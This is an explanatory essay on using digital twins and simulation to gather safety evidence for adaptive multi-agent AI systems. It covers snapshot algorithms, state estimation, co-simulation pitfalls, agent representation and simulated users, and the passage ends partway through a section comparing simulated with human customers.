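# Digital twins and simulation as safety evidence for adaptive multi-agent AI

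## What a digital twin is and what it is asked to prove

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular system that takes in data from that system while it runs. The system it copies, called the real system, may be a machine, a stretch of airspace, a piece of software or a mixture of these. Engineers built the early twins for aircraft and factories, mostly to plan maintenance and tune performance. People now also use twins to test the safety of groups of AI agents, and of updates to those agents, before the agents act on the real system. How much evidence of safety a twin can provide depends on how it is connected to the real system, what changes inside the agents, and above all the exact claim the evidence has to support.

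### Model, shadow and twin

In a simulation, someone sets a model's starting conditions and lets it compute what follows. The model doesn't need a real counterpart; a planner can simulate traffic in a town that nobody has built. The terms digital model, digital shadow and digital twin describe how a model is connected to a real system. *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues, 2018) sorted the manufacturing literature by which data flows between the two are automatic, and most later work follows this scheme.

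In a digital model, no data flow automatically between the model and the real system. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car's computer-aided design drawing. In a digital shadow, data flow automatically from the real system to the model but not back. The example there is a digital dashboard, which tracks the car's speed and mileage but affects neither. In a digital twin in the strict sense, data also flow back automatically, so a change in the twin changes the real system. According to Liu and David (2026), in *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid*, a building whose model takes in temperature readings and adjusts the heating would qualify. They exclude ordinary monitoring software, which controls nothing, and plain closed-loop controllers, which act on the system but hold no model that reflects its state.

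Some definitions do not require the return flow to be fully automatic. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) counts recommendations and corrections as return flow, alongside direct control. The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines a digital twin as a model that mimics the system's structure, context and behaviour, updates dynamically with data from the system, can predict, and informs decisions. Two-way interaction is central to this definition, but a person can be part of it. For example, a twin of an aircraft engine meets the definition if engineers update it after each flight and consult it before scheduling repairs.

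Actual usage is looser still. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* (Tudor, Shargo and colleagues, 2025) examined 149 healthcare studies that claimed to create or evaluate a digital twin. Only 18 met the National Academies' definition. In 17 of those, the twin recommended actions for a person to carry out, and in the other it acted on the patient automatically by controlling a defibrillator. Another 14 were shadows. The largest group, 56 studies, built a model of an individual patient that nobody updated or used for a decision. By contrast, *Systems of Twinned Systems* (Adesanya, Castro Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 studies that combined twins with large systems of independent parts, and classed 66 as full twins, 6 as shadows and 1 as a model. The two counts are compatible because the second review had already excluded studies that described their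 twins poorly, and most of the remaining studies dealt with machines and vehicles, which a computer can adjust directly, whereas it mostly cannot do this with a patient.

*A Survey of Modeling Languages for Automotive Digital Twins* (Pfeiffer, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) reports no common understanding of the term in the car industry, so the word "twin" in a title gives little indication of which data flow where. The survey of a German research consortium received 96 responses, 43 of them complete. Respondents thought twins were most useful for vehicles already on the road.

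For safety testing, the flow of data from the real system into the model matters most, because it makes the results apply to that particular system and not merely to similar ones. The return flow has to be interruptible, since an experiment in a twin of an aircraft must not steer the aircraft. *About Digital Twins, agents, and multiagent systems* (Mariani, Picone and Ricci, 2022) describes this arrangement for a factory, where an agent changes the control settings in the twin and the twin simulates the effects while a switch disconnects it from the real equipment. The paper treats that switch as an engineering challenge in its own right. The results of a safety test usually affect the real system through people, who decide whether to release an update or hold it. For this purpose, "digital twin", or "twin" for short, can cover any model of a particular system that is kept current with data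 from the running system, whether or not the model also sends commands.

The idea of a digital twin predates the term. During the Apollo 13 mission of 1970, NASA used a replica of the spacecraft to work out how to recover from the failure on board. Michael Grieves, who specialized in managing products from design to disposal, described combining a product with a virtual counterpart and a data link in a 2002 talk. The term "digital twin" emerged from NASA's technology planning around 2010, and twins then spread to power grids, communication networks and cities. Work on AI agents also adopted the idea. Mariani and colleagues proposed twins as the environment through which software agents observe and control physical equipment. CSIRO's *RAI Digital Twin*, a design pattern for "responsible AI" from Australia's national science agency, recommends simulating a whole AI system in a twin before and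 during its operation.

### Agents that interact and agents that change

In a multi-agent system, several agents act on a shared environment and affect one another's results. Drivers merging onto a motorway are one example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a software example, a literature review in which a lead agent divides the user's question among subagents that research the parts in parallel.

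An adaptive system changes its behaviour in use, through learning, memory or reconfiguration. A spam filter that learns from the messages its owner marks as junk is adaptive, but it doesn't change the learning rule its makers wrote. A self-modifying system also changes its own code, prompts, tools, goals or learning procedure. A coding assistant does this when it edits the standing instructions it will read at the start of its next session.

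A group can also change while every member stays the same. Adesanya and colleagues give the example of a platoon of autonomous vehicles in city traffic. Each vehicle has its own twin, and the twins jointly set speed and spacing with no central authority. The system changes when a vehicle joins or leaves the traffic.

A tester needs to know which part of an agent has changed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent based on a language model into the model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness is the software that runs the agent's cycle of planning, acting and observing, turning the model's output into actions and feeding the outcomes back. The scaffold gives the model its tools, memory and other services.

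*Updated parameters* are new numbers inside the model, usually after further training. The rest of the agent stays the same, so the people who run the twin can load the new numbers into it without changing anything else. However, they cannot tell from the numbers how the agent's behaviour has changed.

*Changed memory or tools* alter what the model reads or what it can do, but not the model itself. Two copies with the same version number may behave differently after a week of work for different customers. A new tool, such as access to a payment system, lets the agent make kinds of mistakes it could not make before.

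*Rewritten code* changes the harness or the tools themselves. It could, for example, remove the step where a person approves an action. The real system may then contain a part that the twin lacks, and the National Academies warn that after major changes to a physical system, engineers may have to redefine and rebuild much of its virtual counterpart.

Any of these changes can make earlier test results out of date, no matter who makes them. For example, a vendor can ship new code, or an agent can write to its own memory.

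### Why testing each agent alone is not enough

Consider a house with two electric cars and a supply that can carry 10 kilowatts. Each car has a charger that draws 7 kilowatts and an agent that switches it on and off. The rest of the house never draws more than 3 kilowatts. Once a minute, each agent reads the house meter. It switches its charger on if the car needs charge and the meter shows 3 kilowatts or less. It switches the charger off if the meter shows more than 10 kilowatts.

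With one car at home, the load cannot exceed 3 + 7 = 10 kilowatts, so either agent will pass any test it is given alone in this house. Suppose both cars come home on a night when the other appliances draw 2 kilowatts. If the agents read the meter at the same moment, both read 2 kilowatts and start charging, and the load jumps to 16. A minute later both read 16 and stop, and a minute after that both read 2 and start again, so the load is over the limit every other minute. If one agent instead reads the meter half a minute after the other, it reads 9 kilowatts and waits until the first car has finished.

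The fault depends on how the two agents' clocks are timed relative to each other, so testing one agent alone can't reveal it. Testing the pair in a generic simulation could also miss it if the clocks there happened to be staggered. A twin that copied the clocks of this particular house would show it. Now suppose an update makes both agents read the meter whenever the electricity company publishes a new price. Their rules for starting and stopping haven't changed, and each agent still passes alone, but a pair that had worked for months now read it at the same time.

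Franco and Gershenson (2026) state in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that safety is not compositional, meaning that agents which can each be proven safe may still behave unsafely as a group. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, agents that share a base model or tools may fail in correlated ways, though evidence of this from deployed systems remains limited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises those who deploy agents to test for behaviour that emerges from their interaction, even if each agent has passed its own evaluation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that multi-agent failures often emerge unexpectedly and are hard to demonstrate in the laboratory. A realistic twin is therefore desirable, but the absence of failures in one should not be given too much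 weight.

### Claim, argument and data

Test results become useful for a decision as part of a safety case. The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* defines safety cases as "structured arguments for why systems pose an acceptably low level of risk". A safety case contains a claim, data, and an argument from the data to the claim. For the two chargers, the claim might be that the load in this house will stay within 10 kilowatts while both agents run the present version. The data would be logs of simulated nights and records comparing the twin's predicted load with the meter's readings. The argument would be roughly that the absence of overloads in the simulation is a reason to expect none in the house, because the twin reproduces the meter's readings and the agents' timing closely enough, the simulated nights include the kinds of night that will occur in the house, and the agents in the house are the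 ones that were tested.

Any of those steps can be false even if every log is correct. CSIRO lists dependence on the simulation model's quality as a drawback of its own pattern. The data that would support the step from twin to reality are also easy to leave out. Of the 149 healthcare studies that Tudor and colleagues reviewed, only two explicitly mentioned the standard set of checks: whether the code solves its equations correctly, whether the model matches the real world, and how uncertain its results are.

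A proof of safety would remove the need to sample nights, and someone could probably write one for a device as simple as the charger. Franco and Gershenson show that no method can decide whether every possible AI agent is safe, though this does not rule out a proof for a particular agent. Their argument uses an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent does harm requires predicting whether the first program finishes, and no algorithm can do that for every program (the halting problem). Limits on memory and running time make the question decidable, but they show that it remains intractable in the worst case. In practice, most evidence about language-model agents with powerful tools will have to come from tests, and people may use simulations to support claims of very different strength.

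One simulated run that produces a failure is enough to show that the failure can happen. The twin can be crude, as long as the conditions of that run can arise in reality. An engineer can often check this directly, in the example by looking at the two clocks. A search that finds no failure does not settle whether the failure can happen.

Showing that a new version fails less often than the last requires running both in the twin under the same conditions. Errors in the twin that affect both versions alike tend to cancel out in the comparison.

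"The failure rate is below x" gets no help from cancellation. Here the twin has to be right about the size of the effect.

In the charger example, a single error in the twin can make one of these claims wrong while leaving the others true. Suppose the maker changes the agents so that each reads the meter at a random second of the minute. The twin's meter shows a change in load at once, so in the twin the agents now clash only if both draw the same second. This happens on 1 in 60, or 1.7%, of the nights when both cars are waiting. The old version, with its synchronized clocks, clashed on every such night. But if the real meter lags by ten seconds, the agents will clash whenever their chosen seconds are less than ten apart, which has a 29% chance. The failure can still happen, and the new version is still better than the old, but the twin's estimate of the failure rate is too low by a factor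 of more than seventeen.

The twin can also rank fixes in the wrong order. In a rival fix, one agent always reads the meter five seconds after the other. This pair never clashes in the twin, so it beats the random version. But the real house has a slow meter, so the second agent always reads a figure from before the first one started, and the pair clashes every time. The ranking is wrong because the rival fix depends on the meter's speed, which the twin models incorrectly.

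A claim about the absolute rate of overloads requires a correct meter and simulated nights that match real ones in how often both cars are waiting while the rest of the house draws little. It also requires enough simulated nights to bound the rate of a rare event. Less than one overload in ten years of nightly charging means a rate below about 1 in 3,650 nights, and a few hundred simulated nights without an overload cannot establish that.

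## Building a twin of a distributed system and keeping it up to date

A distributed system consists of parts that run on separate machines and coordinate by sending messages. Most multi-agent systems are distributed. A twin of such a system needs data feeds that supply measurements, a state store that holds the latest estimate of the system's condition, and component models that compute how each part behaves. It also needs a clock that synchronizes the models and an interface through which the agents under test read and act.

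### From data feeds to the agents' interface

do Amaral and Sofia (2026), in *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments*, built a small twin that has all of these parts. It copies five Raspberry Pi computers on a shared Wi-Fi network. A monitoring program collects traffic counts, processor load and memory use at a fixed interval, for example every 15 seconds, and scripts send test traffic to measure delay and loss. Readings from the real network and from the twin go into the same database under the same names, with a label for their origin. The clocks on both sides have to agree, or nobody can line the readings up.

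What engineers measure, and how often, limits what the twin can show. *Towards Digital Twin-enabled DevOps for CPS providing Architecture-Based Service Adaptation & Verification* (Dobaj, Seidl and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting accuracy "twinning fidelity". It describes industrial plants whose control computers have to respond within a fraction of a millisecond, on a network that operators keep strictly separate from the office network. With a reading every 15 seconds, more than 15,000 control cycles could pass between readings, and a model would have to estimate what happened during them.

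The state store therefore holds estimates as well as readings. *Constraint Hypergraphs as a Unifying Framework for Digital Twins* (2025) calls a twin unnecessary when people can measure every state directly. That is reasonable for monitoring, but a tester would still need the twin, because measuring the present system does not show what an untried update will do. The store must also hold everything a simulated run needs to start. In *Darpan* (2026), a framework for twins of computing systems, a snapshot contains the system's state, the internal states of the component models, their version identifiers and the simulated time. The snapshot cannot be changed, so all the runs in a comparison start from the same point.

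Component models can be physical equations, models learned from data, or the real software running in an emulator. In the house with two chargers, an equation could describe the batteries, a model trained on old meter readings could estimate the other appliances' evening demand, and the chargers' own software could run in an emulator. (The next section covers agents that can't be copied.) *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) matches the type of simulation to the problem. Discrete-event models, in which the state changes only at particular moments, suit logistics and networks. Continuous models suit heat, chemistry and electrical power. Monte Carlo models, which draw random samples, suit processes in which chance plays a large part.

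Adding detail to a model slows it down. In *Multi-Fidelity Digital Twins*, Arrieta (2021) simulated 52 seconds of driving to test a lane-keeping system. The run took 239 seconds with a virtual radar and 23 seconds with a simple rule that used the other vehicle's position directly. The car's path hardly changed, but the scene contained only one other vehicle. The simple rule also works as if the radar were always right, so a tester couldn't use the faster version to find failures in which the radar misses something.

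The twin's clock keeps simulated time, which may run faster or slower than real time. It has to keep each model from running past any time when another model could affect it. Real software in an emulator usually reads the host computer's clock, which ties the whole twin to real time unless the emulator supplies a simulated clock.

The twin's interface should give the agents the same calls, units, permissions and error messages as the real system. For example, if the house's meter rounds to the nearest kilowatt and the twin's doesn't, a charger set to start when its meter reads 3 kilowatts or less will start in the house but wait in the twin at a true load of 3.4 kilowatts.

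### Why a distributed system has no single current state

Suppose the makers of the two chargers stop relying on the meter and introduce a single permit, a message that the agents pass back and forth. An agent may charge only while it holds the permit, so the load can never exceed 10 kilowatts.

An engineer copying this system into a twin records agent A at 21:00:00, when A has the permit. A second later, A finishes charging and sends the permit to B, which receives it at 21:00:03. The engineer records B at 21:00:04, when B has the permit, so her copy contains two permits. If the other appliances draw 2 kilowatts, the twin will show a load of 16 kilowatts, which cannot occur in the house.

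Recording both agents at the same moment doesn't solve the problem. At 21:00:02 the permit is in transit and neither agent has it, so no car will ever charge again in a twin that starts from these two records. The twin will show no overloads even if the permit scheme has a serious fault. This error is more dangerous than the false alarm because it looks like evidence of safety.

No machine in the system can observe the state of all the others at one instant. Each agent has access only to its own memory and the messages it sends and receives. The agents' clocks disagree slightly, and a request for another agent's state takes time to arrive. Anyone who wants the state of the whole system has to assemble it from records that were made at different times but are consistent with each other.

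Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, published an algorithm that does this without stopping the system. It uses a special message, the marker, which has no effect on the agents' normal work. The algorithm assumes that each channel (a one-way connection from one agent to another) loses nothing and delivers messages in the order in which the sender sent them. The rules are:

1. An agent that starts a snapshot records its own state. It then sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else there.
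2. An agent that receives its first marker records its own state, records the channel on which the marker came as empty, and sends markers in the same way.
3. An agent that has already recorded its state and receives a marker on another channel records that channel's contents. These are the messages that arrived on it after the agent recorded its own state and before the marker.

Here is what happens if B starts a snapshot while A still has the permit:

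- **21:00:00.** B records "no permit", sends a marker to A, and begins a list of whatever arrives from A.
- **21:00:01.** A has not received the marker yet. It finishes charging and sends the permit to B.
- **21:00:02.** B's marker reaches A. A records "no permit", records the channel from B as empty, and sends a marker to B.
- **21:00:03.** The permit reaches B, which starts charging as usual and adds the permit to its list.
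- **21:00:04.** A's marker reaches B. B closes the list and records it as the contents of the channel from A.

The snapshot has no permit at A, none at B, and one on its way from A to B. A twin that starts from this snapshot will begin by delivering the permit to B. The algorithm also prevents a snapshot from showing the permit at both A and B. If A had recorded its state while holding the permit, it would have sent its marker before the permit, so B would have recorded its state before the permit arrived.

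Princeton University's lecture slides *L7 snapshots* (2022) explain that a snapshot of N agents is complete when each agent has received a marker on all N − 1 of its incoming channels. For 100 agents that can all message one another, this takes 9,900 markers. A server can collect the agents' records later.

The snapshot may show a state that never occurred. Suppose A records its state and sends its marker, then switches on a status light, and B switches on its own light a moment later, before the marker arrives. The snapshot shows B's light on and A's off, even though A's came on first. Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could still have passed through the recorded state on its way from its actual state at the start of the recording to its actual state at the end. In this example, neither light affected the other, so they could have come on in the opposite order. The snapshot is therefore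 a sound starting point for a what-if run, but it isn't a log of what happened and can't reliably show whether a brief overload took place.

The proof covers only influence that travels by message. The original chargers, which had no permit, also affect each other through the wiring of the house, and a change in load can't carry a marker. A may record itself as charging and then stop. B reads the lower load on the meter, starts charging, and then receives A's marker and records itself as charging. The snapshot again shows both cars charging. For physical influences, engineers have to rely on synchronized clocks and on readings frequent enough to catch the change.

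Recording a single part can be difficult too, because it must not change while it is being recorded. According to *Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* (2025), a database that keeps several copies of its data could not complete any transaction on a copy while recording it. The paper proposes having one copy take an initial snapshot and then bring that snapshot to a consistent state while work continues.

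*Planarian* (2026) addresses the same difficulty for AI agents that run programs and call online services. It freezes the agent's processes, records them and the files, captures the state of the remote services, and then lets the agent continue. It can't freeze an outside service that has no way to pause, so it takes the snapshot between two of the agent's tool calls. The snapshot is consistent only if no other user of the service can change what the agent sees there. Two agents that share a calendar or bank account but have separate snapshots would violate this assumption.

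### Correcting the twin with new measurements

A snapshot starts to go out of date as soon as it is complete. For quantities that vary smoothly, such as temperature or battery charge, the twin's software can repeatedly predict the next value with the model and then move the prediction towards the new measurement. The Kalman filter is the standard rule for how far to move it.

Let *x* be the estimate and *P* its variance, which measures uncertainty as the square of the typical error. The model predicts that the quantity will change by *u*, and errors in the model add variance *Q*. The measurement is *z*, with variance *R*.

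Predict: *x′* = *x* + *u* and *P′* = *P* + *Q*

Update: *K* = *P′* / (*P′* + *R*), then *x* = *x′* + *K*(*z* − *x′*) and *P* = (1 − *K*)*P′*

The number *K*, called the gain, lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the prediction is much less certain than the measurement, and close to 0 in the opposite case.

Suppose the twin's estimate of the energy in a car's battery at 21:00 is 20 kilowatt-hours, with variance 1. The charger delivers 7 kilowatts for an hour, so the prediction for 22:00 is 27. Some of the energy may be lost as heat or used to warm the cabin, which adds 3 to the variance, making it 4. The car then reports 24, with variance 1. The gain is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 27 + 0.8 × (24 − 27) = 24.6. Its variance is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than that of either the prediction or the measurement.

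If the reading doesn't arrive, the software can only predict, and the variance grows from 1 to 4, then 7, then 10 over three hours. This is harmless if the twin's users account for the growing uncertainty. But readings often go missing when they are most needed, since an overloaded network may also drop the messages that report the overload.

A late reading does more damage if the software treats it as new. Suppose the 22:00 reading of 24 arrives at 23:00, when the prediction is 34 with variance 7. If the software treats it as a 23:00 reading, the gain is 7/8, and the estimate drops to 25.25 with a variance of about 0.9. The software should instead go back to 22:00, apply the reading there to get 24.6, and predict forward again to 31.6. The estimate of 25.25 is more than 6 kilowatt-hours too low, although its variance implies a typical error of less than 1. The state store therefore needs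 to keep past estimates and record both when each measurement was made and when it arrived.

Frequent correction can also hide a bad model. If the battery gains 4 kilowatt-hours each hour and the model predicts 7, hourly readings will keep the estimate within 1 kilowatt-hour of the truth. But a what-if run simulates the future, where there are no readings to correct it, so after eight simulated hours its estimate will be about 24 kilowatt-hours too high. Engineers therefore have to correct the model's parameters as well as the estimated state.

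The filter also can't average every kind of state. An agent either has the permit or doesn't, so an estimate of 0.6 permits is useless. For such states, the twin needs an exact copy, or it has to keep several possible versions of the system and give each a probability.

A fixed twin of a Wi-Fi network can quickly become wrong. On do Amaral and Sofia's network, the daily median delay ranged from 10.6 to 47.7 milliseconds. They describe a way to adjust the twin's delays continuously from live measurements, but they tested only a version whose settings came from earlier measurements.

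### Joining separate simulators

Experts in power, traffic and communications each have their own simulators, and rewriting them as one program would take years. In co-simulation, the simulators stay separate and exchange values at set times. For systems made of many twins, Adesanya and colleagues suggest the Functional Mock-up Interface, a standard for such exchanges. Between exchanges, each simulator typically treats the values it received from the others as constant.

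The length of the time step can therefore change the result. Chargers that read the meter at a random second of the minute clash 1.7% of the time if the meter responds at once. But if one simulator runs the agents, another computes the load, and the simulators exchange values every 10 seconds, the second agent can't detect that the first has started until the next exchange. The agents then clash whenever they choose seconds in the same 10-second block, which happens 17% of the time (1 in 6), ten times as often as in the house. A long step can also hide failures, because an overload that begins and ends between two exchanges never reaches the other simulator.

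A co-simulation with too long a step can even create an instability. For example, a controller might reduce an excess load at a rate proportional to the excess, so that an excess of 4 kilowatts initially falls by 4 kilowatts per second. The real excess falls smoothly to about 0.3 kilowatts after 2.5 seconds. In a co-simulation with a step of 2.5 seconds, the controller keeps removing 4 kilowatts per second for the whole first step. The excess goes from 4 to −6, then to 9, then to −13.5, and the swings keep growing. With a step of 0.1 seconds, the simulated excess after one second is 1.39 kilowatts, close to the true value of 1.47.

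A simple check is to halve the step and see whether the result changes. But shorter steps take more time to run, and Arrieta notes that communication between the tools already slows co-simulation. He also cites an experiment in which the same twin gave different results for the same scenario in two simulators. Getting the same result with both step lengths therefore doesn't guarantee that the simulators are right.

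### Running the real software

When the real system is largely software, engineers can run that software in the twin instead of modeling it. In 2017 Microsoft described CrystalNet, which copied its production networks by running the network devices' real software, with its production settings, in containers and virtual machines (isolated environments that share a physical computer). Engineers could start a copy of thousands of devices within minutes and test a planned change with their usual tools. Such an emulator runs the devices' software but not their specialized chips, so it is better at showing where traffic will go than how fast it will travel.

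Building a twin of a network took a cloud company's resources in 2017, but a twin of a small network now fits on a single machine. The one built by do Amaral and Sofia uses Containerlab, a free tool that creates a network of containers from one text file in seconds. It imitates Wi-Fi by adding delay, loss and a speed limit to ordinary wired traffic. The median round-trip delay was 22.7 milliseconds in the twin and 22.3 in the real network. But 5% of delays were above 232.6 milliseconds in the real network, compared with 26.8 in the twin. They measured the two at different times, so changes in the real network could explain some of the difference. The tool they used to imitate Wi-Fi also can't generate the occasional delays of several seconds that real Wi-Fi produces, so an agent that fails when a message is very late would pass its test in this twin.

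The emulator also introduced a fault. The program that limits the speed has an allowance for short bursts, and if that allowance is too small, full-size packets can't leave and throughput falls to zero. Using smaller packets avoided the problem but changed the protocol's behaviour. Even in a twin that runs real software, a tester has to find out whether a failure comes from the software or from the equipment around it.

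An emulated network is also hard to rerun exactly, because the host computer may run its programs in a different order each time. Deterministic simulation testing removes this variation by running the whole system inside one program, which supplies a simulated clock, a simulated network and random numbers. The random numbers are computed from a single number, the seed, and determine how long each message takes, which machine crashes and which event comes next. The same seed with the same code gives the same run, so a developer can repeat a failure as often as necessary, even if it occurs only once in a million runs. FoundationDB's developers built and tested their distributed database this way.

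A seed reproduces a run only if everything goes through the simulated parts, and a single call to the real clock can make two runs differ. A seed can also stop reproducing a run when the code changes. If an update makes a charger draw one extra random number, every later number is used for something different, and the old seed no longer produces the situation that caused the failure. A developer who wants to test the repair should therefore save the sequence of events along with the seed.

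Agents built on remote language models don't fit this scheme well. The provider's computer usually chooses each word at random from the likely ones, and the customer may be unable to control the seed. Even if the model always picks the most likely word, its calculations can vary slightly because the order of additions affects rounding. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers process requests from many customers together, and the order of additions can depend on how many requests arrive at once. When two words are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks. The rest of the answer then differs, and so does everything other agents do in response. The provider may also change or withdraw the model.

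Testers can record the model's answers and reuse them until the update under test makes an agent send a different request. From then on, they need new answers from the model, and they can repeat the run many times and report how often it fails. If they run the model on their own machines, they can also make its output repeatable by keeping the hardware, software and grouping of requests the same, though this usually slows the model down.

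### How engineers combine twins in practice

A large system may already have twins of its parts. Of the 80 studies that Adesanya and colleagues reviewed, 49 combined several twins and 31 built a twin of a larger system as a whole. The review sorts the designs by who sets the goals and who coordinates.

| Arrangement | Who sets the goals | Who coordinates | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central twin | A central twin | 26 |
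| Acknowledged | The individual systems | A central twin | 31 |
| Collaborative | The systems jointly, in advance | The systems among themselves | 19 |
| Virtual | Each system for itself | The systems among themselves | 4 |

Nearly three quarters of the designs have a central twin, which is a natural place to start a snapshot and collect the records. Without one, the owners of the separate twins have to agree on who does this and how much of their agents' internal state to share.

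The most common difficulty, reported in 26 of the 80 studies, was getting the twins to exchange and use each other's data, and 11 reported problems with synchronization. Only 36 relied on any standard. Some designs switch to a simpler local twin when communication fails. In total, 41 studies dealt with reliability in their architecture, but only 3 evaluated it. Nine studies had reached at least a prototype working in its real environment. Long-term change in the system received the least attention, with only 30 studies covering it fully, so most of the published designs offer little help with agents that change from month to month.

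## Representing agents, people and tools inside the twin

To test a group of agents, a twin must represent not only machines and networks but also the agents under test, the other agents and people they deal with, and the tools they call. Engineers can include an agent as its actual code, which keeps learning in the twin; as a frozen copy, which no longer changes; or as a behaviour model, which predicts what the agent would do.

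### Actual code, frozen copy or behaviour model

Suppose the agents controlling the two chargers learn when to charge. Each car needs one hour of charging a night, at midnight or at 3 a.m. Every morning, each agent looks up the house's load in both hours, subtracts its own charger's share, and picks the hour with the lower remaining load for the next night. The other appliances draw 2 kilowatts at midnight, when the dishwasher runs, and 0.5 at 3 a.m. Agent A currently charges at midnight and agent B at 3 a.m. Each agent calculates a higher load for the other hour, so neither switches, and the house's load never exceeds 9 kilowatts.

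Then B's car is away for a night. A now finds 2 kilowatts at midnight and 0.5 at 3 a.m., so it moves to 3 a.m. The next night both cars charge at 3 a.m. and the load reaches 14.5 kilowatts. In the morning each agent finds the other's 7 kilowatts at 3 a.m. and moves to midnight, so both cars charge at the same time again. They keep moving together and overload the house every night.

Frozen copies from before the trip would never show this failure. A would charge at midnight and B at 3 a.m. every simulated night, no matter how often a car was away. A behaviour model fitted to months of meter readings would do the same. The agents' actual code shows the failure as soon as engineers simulate a night with one car missing, but only if they also copy each agent's memory. Without it, the agents would behave as if newly installed and might both start at the same default hour and clash at once, which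 would be weak evidence about a pair that settled long ago.

| Form | Memory | Learning procedure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual code | Starts from the snapshot, then changes with events in the twin | Runs as in the real system | The agent also learns from the twin's errors |
| Frozen copy | Stays as it was in the snapshot | Switched off | Results expire as the real agent learns |
| Behaviour model | Only what past behaviour reveals | Missing, unless the modeler adds one | Unreliable in situations absent from the data |

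A twin has to include more when its agents learn. If its appliance model leaves out the dishwasher, agent A finds less load at midnight than at 3 a.m. and keeps charging then, so the twin shows no overload. The missing 2 kilowatts wouldn't have taken a single charger over the limit, but they change what the agent learns. Engineers also have to copy more than the learned values. Many learning agents keep past examples and a schedule for how often to try something new, and a copy without these will learn differently from the original. After the test, someone has to discard what the copy learned, or the real agent will start work with behavior learned in the simulation.

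A frozen copy is a good choice for comparing two versions on the same day, since nothing else varies. It is easy to freeze only part of a language-model agent, though. If the model's parameters are fixed but the agent can still write notes, its behaviour will keep changing. If it can't write notes, it may fail at a long task that the real agent would finish.

Behaviour models are unavoidable for people and for agents whose owners won't share the code, but they are a poor substitute for the actual agents under test. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) advise testers to configure simulated agents exactly as they will run in deployment. A new tool or a reworded instruction can change a group's behaviour so much that the tester is in effect testing a different agent.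 The report also suggests rewording the instructions without changing their meaning, to see whether the group's behaviour depends on the wording.

Testers also have to decide which agents are under test. This isn't obvious when the twin itself consists of agents, as in a model of a city's transport system that Mariani and colleagues cite. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) requires testers to decide this before each run. Suppose a company's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, which promises a delivery it can't make. The broken promise is a failure of the tested system if both agents are under test, but if the supplier's agent is part of the environment, it is a difficulty the purchasing agent has to handle.

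### Replay and reactive simulation

The easiest way to represent other parties is to replay a recording of them. The recorded behaviour is real, but it responds to what the original system did. A reactive simulation instead uses models of the other parties that respond to the system under test.

Suppose a developer has a recording of a test drive in which the test car was travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with another car 30 metres behind it at the same speed. The developer replays the scene with new software, which detects a pedestrian at the kerb and slows the test car to 15 metres per second over 2.5 seconds. The car behind keeps to its recorded path because it cannot react to the change. It gains 6.25 metres while the test car is slowing and 5 metres every second after that, so it hits the test car 7.25 seconds after the slowing began.

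This is a false failure, because on a real road the driver behind would have braked too. If she slowed in the same way 1.5 seconds later, the gap would shrink by 7.5 metres, to 22.5 metres, and there would be no collision. A developer who trusted the replay might conclude that the new software is too cautious and make it less willing to slow down for pedestrians.

Replay can also produce a false pass. In a second recording, the test car is joining a motorway at 20 metres per second, and another car is 20 metres behind in the target lane, travelling at 25. The old software signals early. The other driver slows to 20 metres per second over 2.5 seconds in response, leaving a gap of 13.75 metres. The new software has a fault and never signals before it moves over at three seconds. In the replay the other car slows anyway, and the test car merges safely. In reality the other driver would have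 had no reason to slow. When the test car moved over, she would have been 5 metres behind it and closing at 5 metres per second, with one second left to avoid a crash.

A reactive simulation gets these cases right only if its drivers are realistic. A simulated driver who reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared would use about 2.6 of the 5 metres and avoid the collision, but one who needs 1.5 seconds to react would crash. The faulty merge would therefore also pass in a simulation whose drivers react too quickly.

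Replay is reliable as long as the system under test does what the original did, or differs only in ways the other parties couldn't have noticed. It works well for checking whether new software recognizes the pedestrian. In a conversation, replay can become unreliable after the agent's first sentence, because a recorded customer can't answer a question that nobody asked in the original conversation. Wang and colleagues therefore warn testers not to infer from a recording how a person would have responded to something new.

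### Language models as users and tools

Testers of customer-service agents often have a language model play the customer. In τ-bench, a widely used set of 165 tasks for shops and airlines, the model receives a customer's goal, such as returning an item, and writes the customer's messages. The agent answers, looks up orders and changes records, and a program checks whether the database ends in the correct state. Testers also use language models to play other companies' agents.

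The tools in τ-bench are working programs that act on a database made for the test. When testers can't copy a tool, they can replay recorded answers or have a language model invent them, as OpenAI did in a study described later. An invented answer may contradict an earlier one. If a simulated shop confirms a cancellation and later lists the order as active, the agent may fail for a reason that would never arise in the real shop.

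Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with people and kept the rest of the test the same. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. They first ran each shop task five times with a simulated customer, then chose 18 tasks, three at each success level from 0% to 100%. Each participant did four of them. The agent was GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

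The agent succeeded in 45.2% of the tasks with the American participants, compared with an average of 50% in simulation, which was set by how the tasks were chosen. The averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly offset each other. Tasks that had always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while tasks that had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation did so only 39.0% of the time. Across difficulty levels, the typical gap between simulated and actual success rates was 15.1 percentage points.

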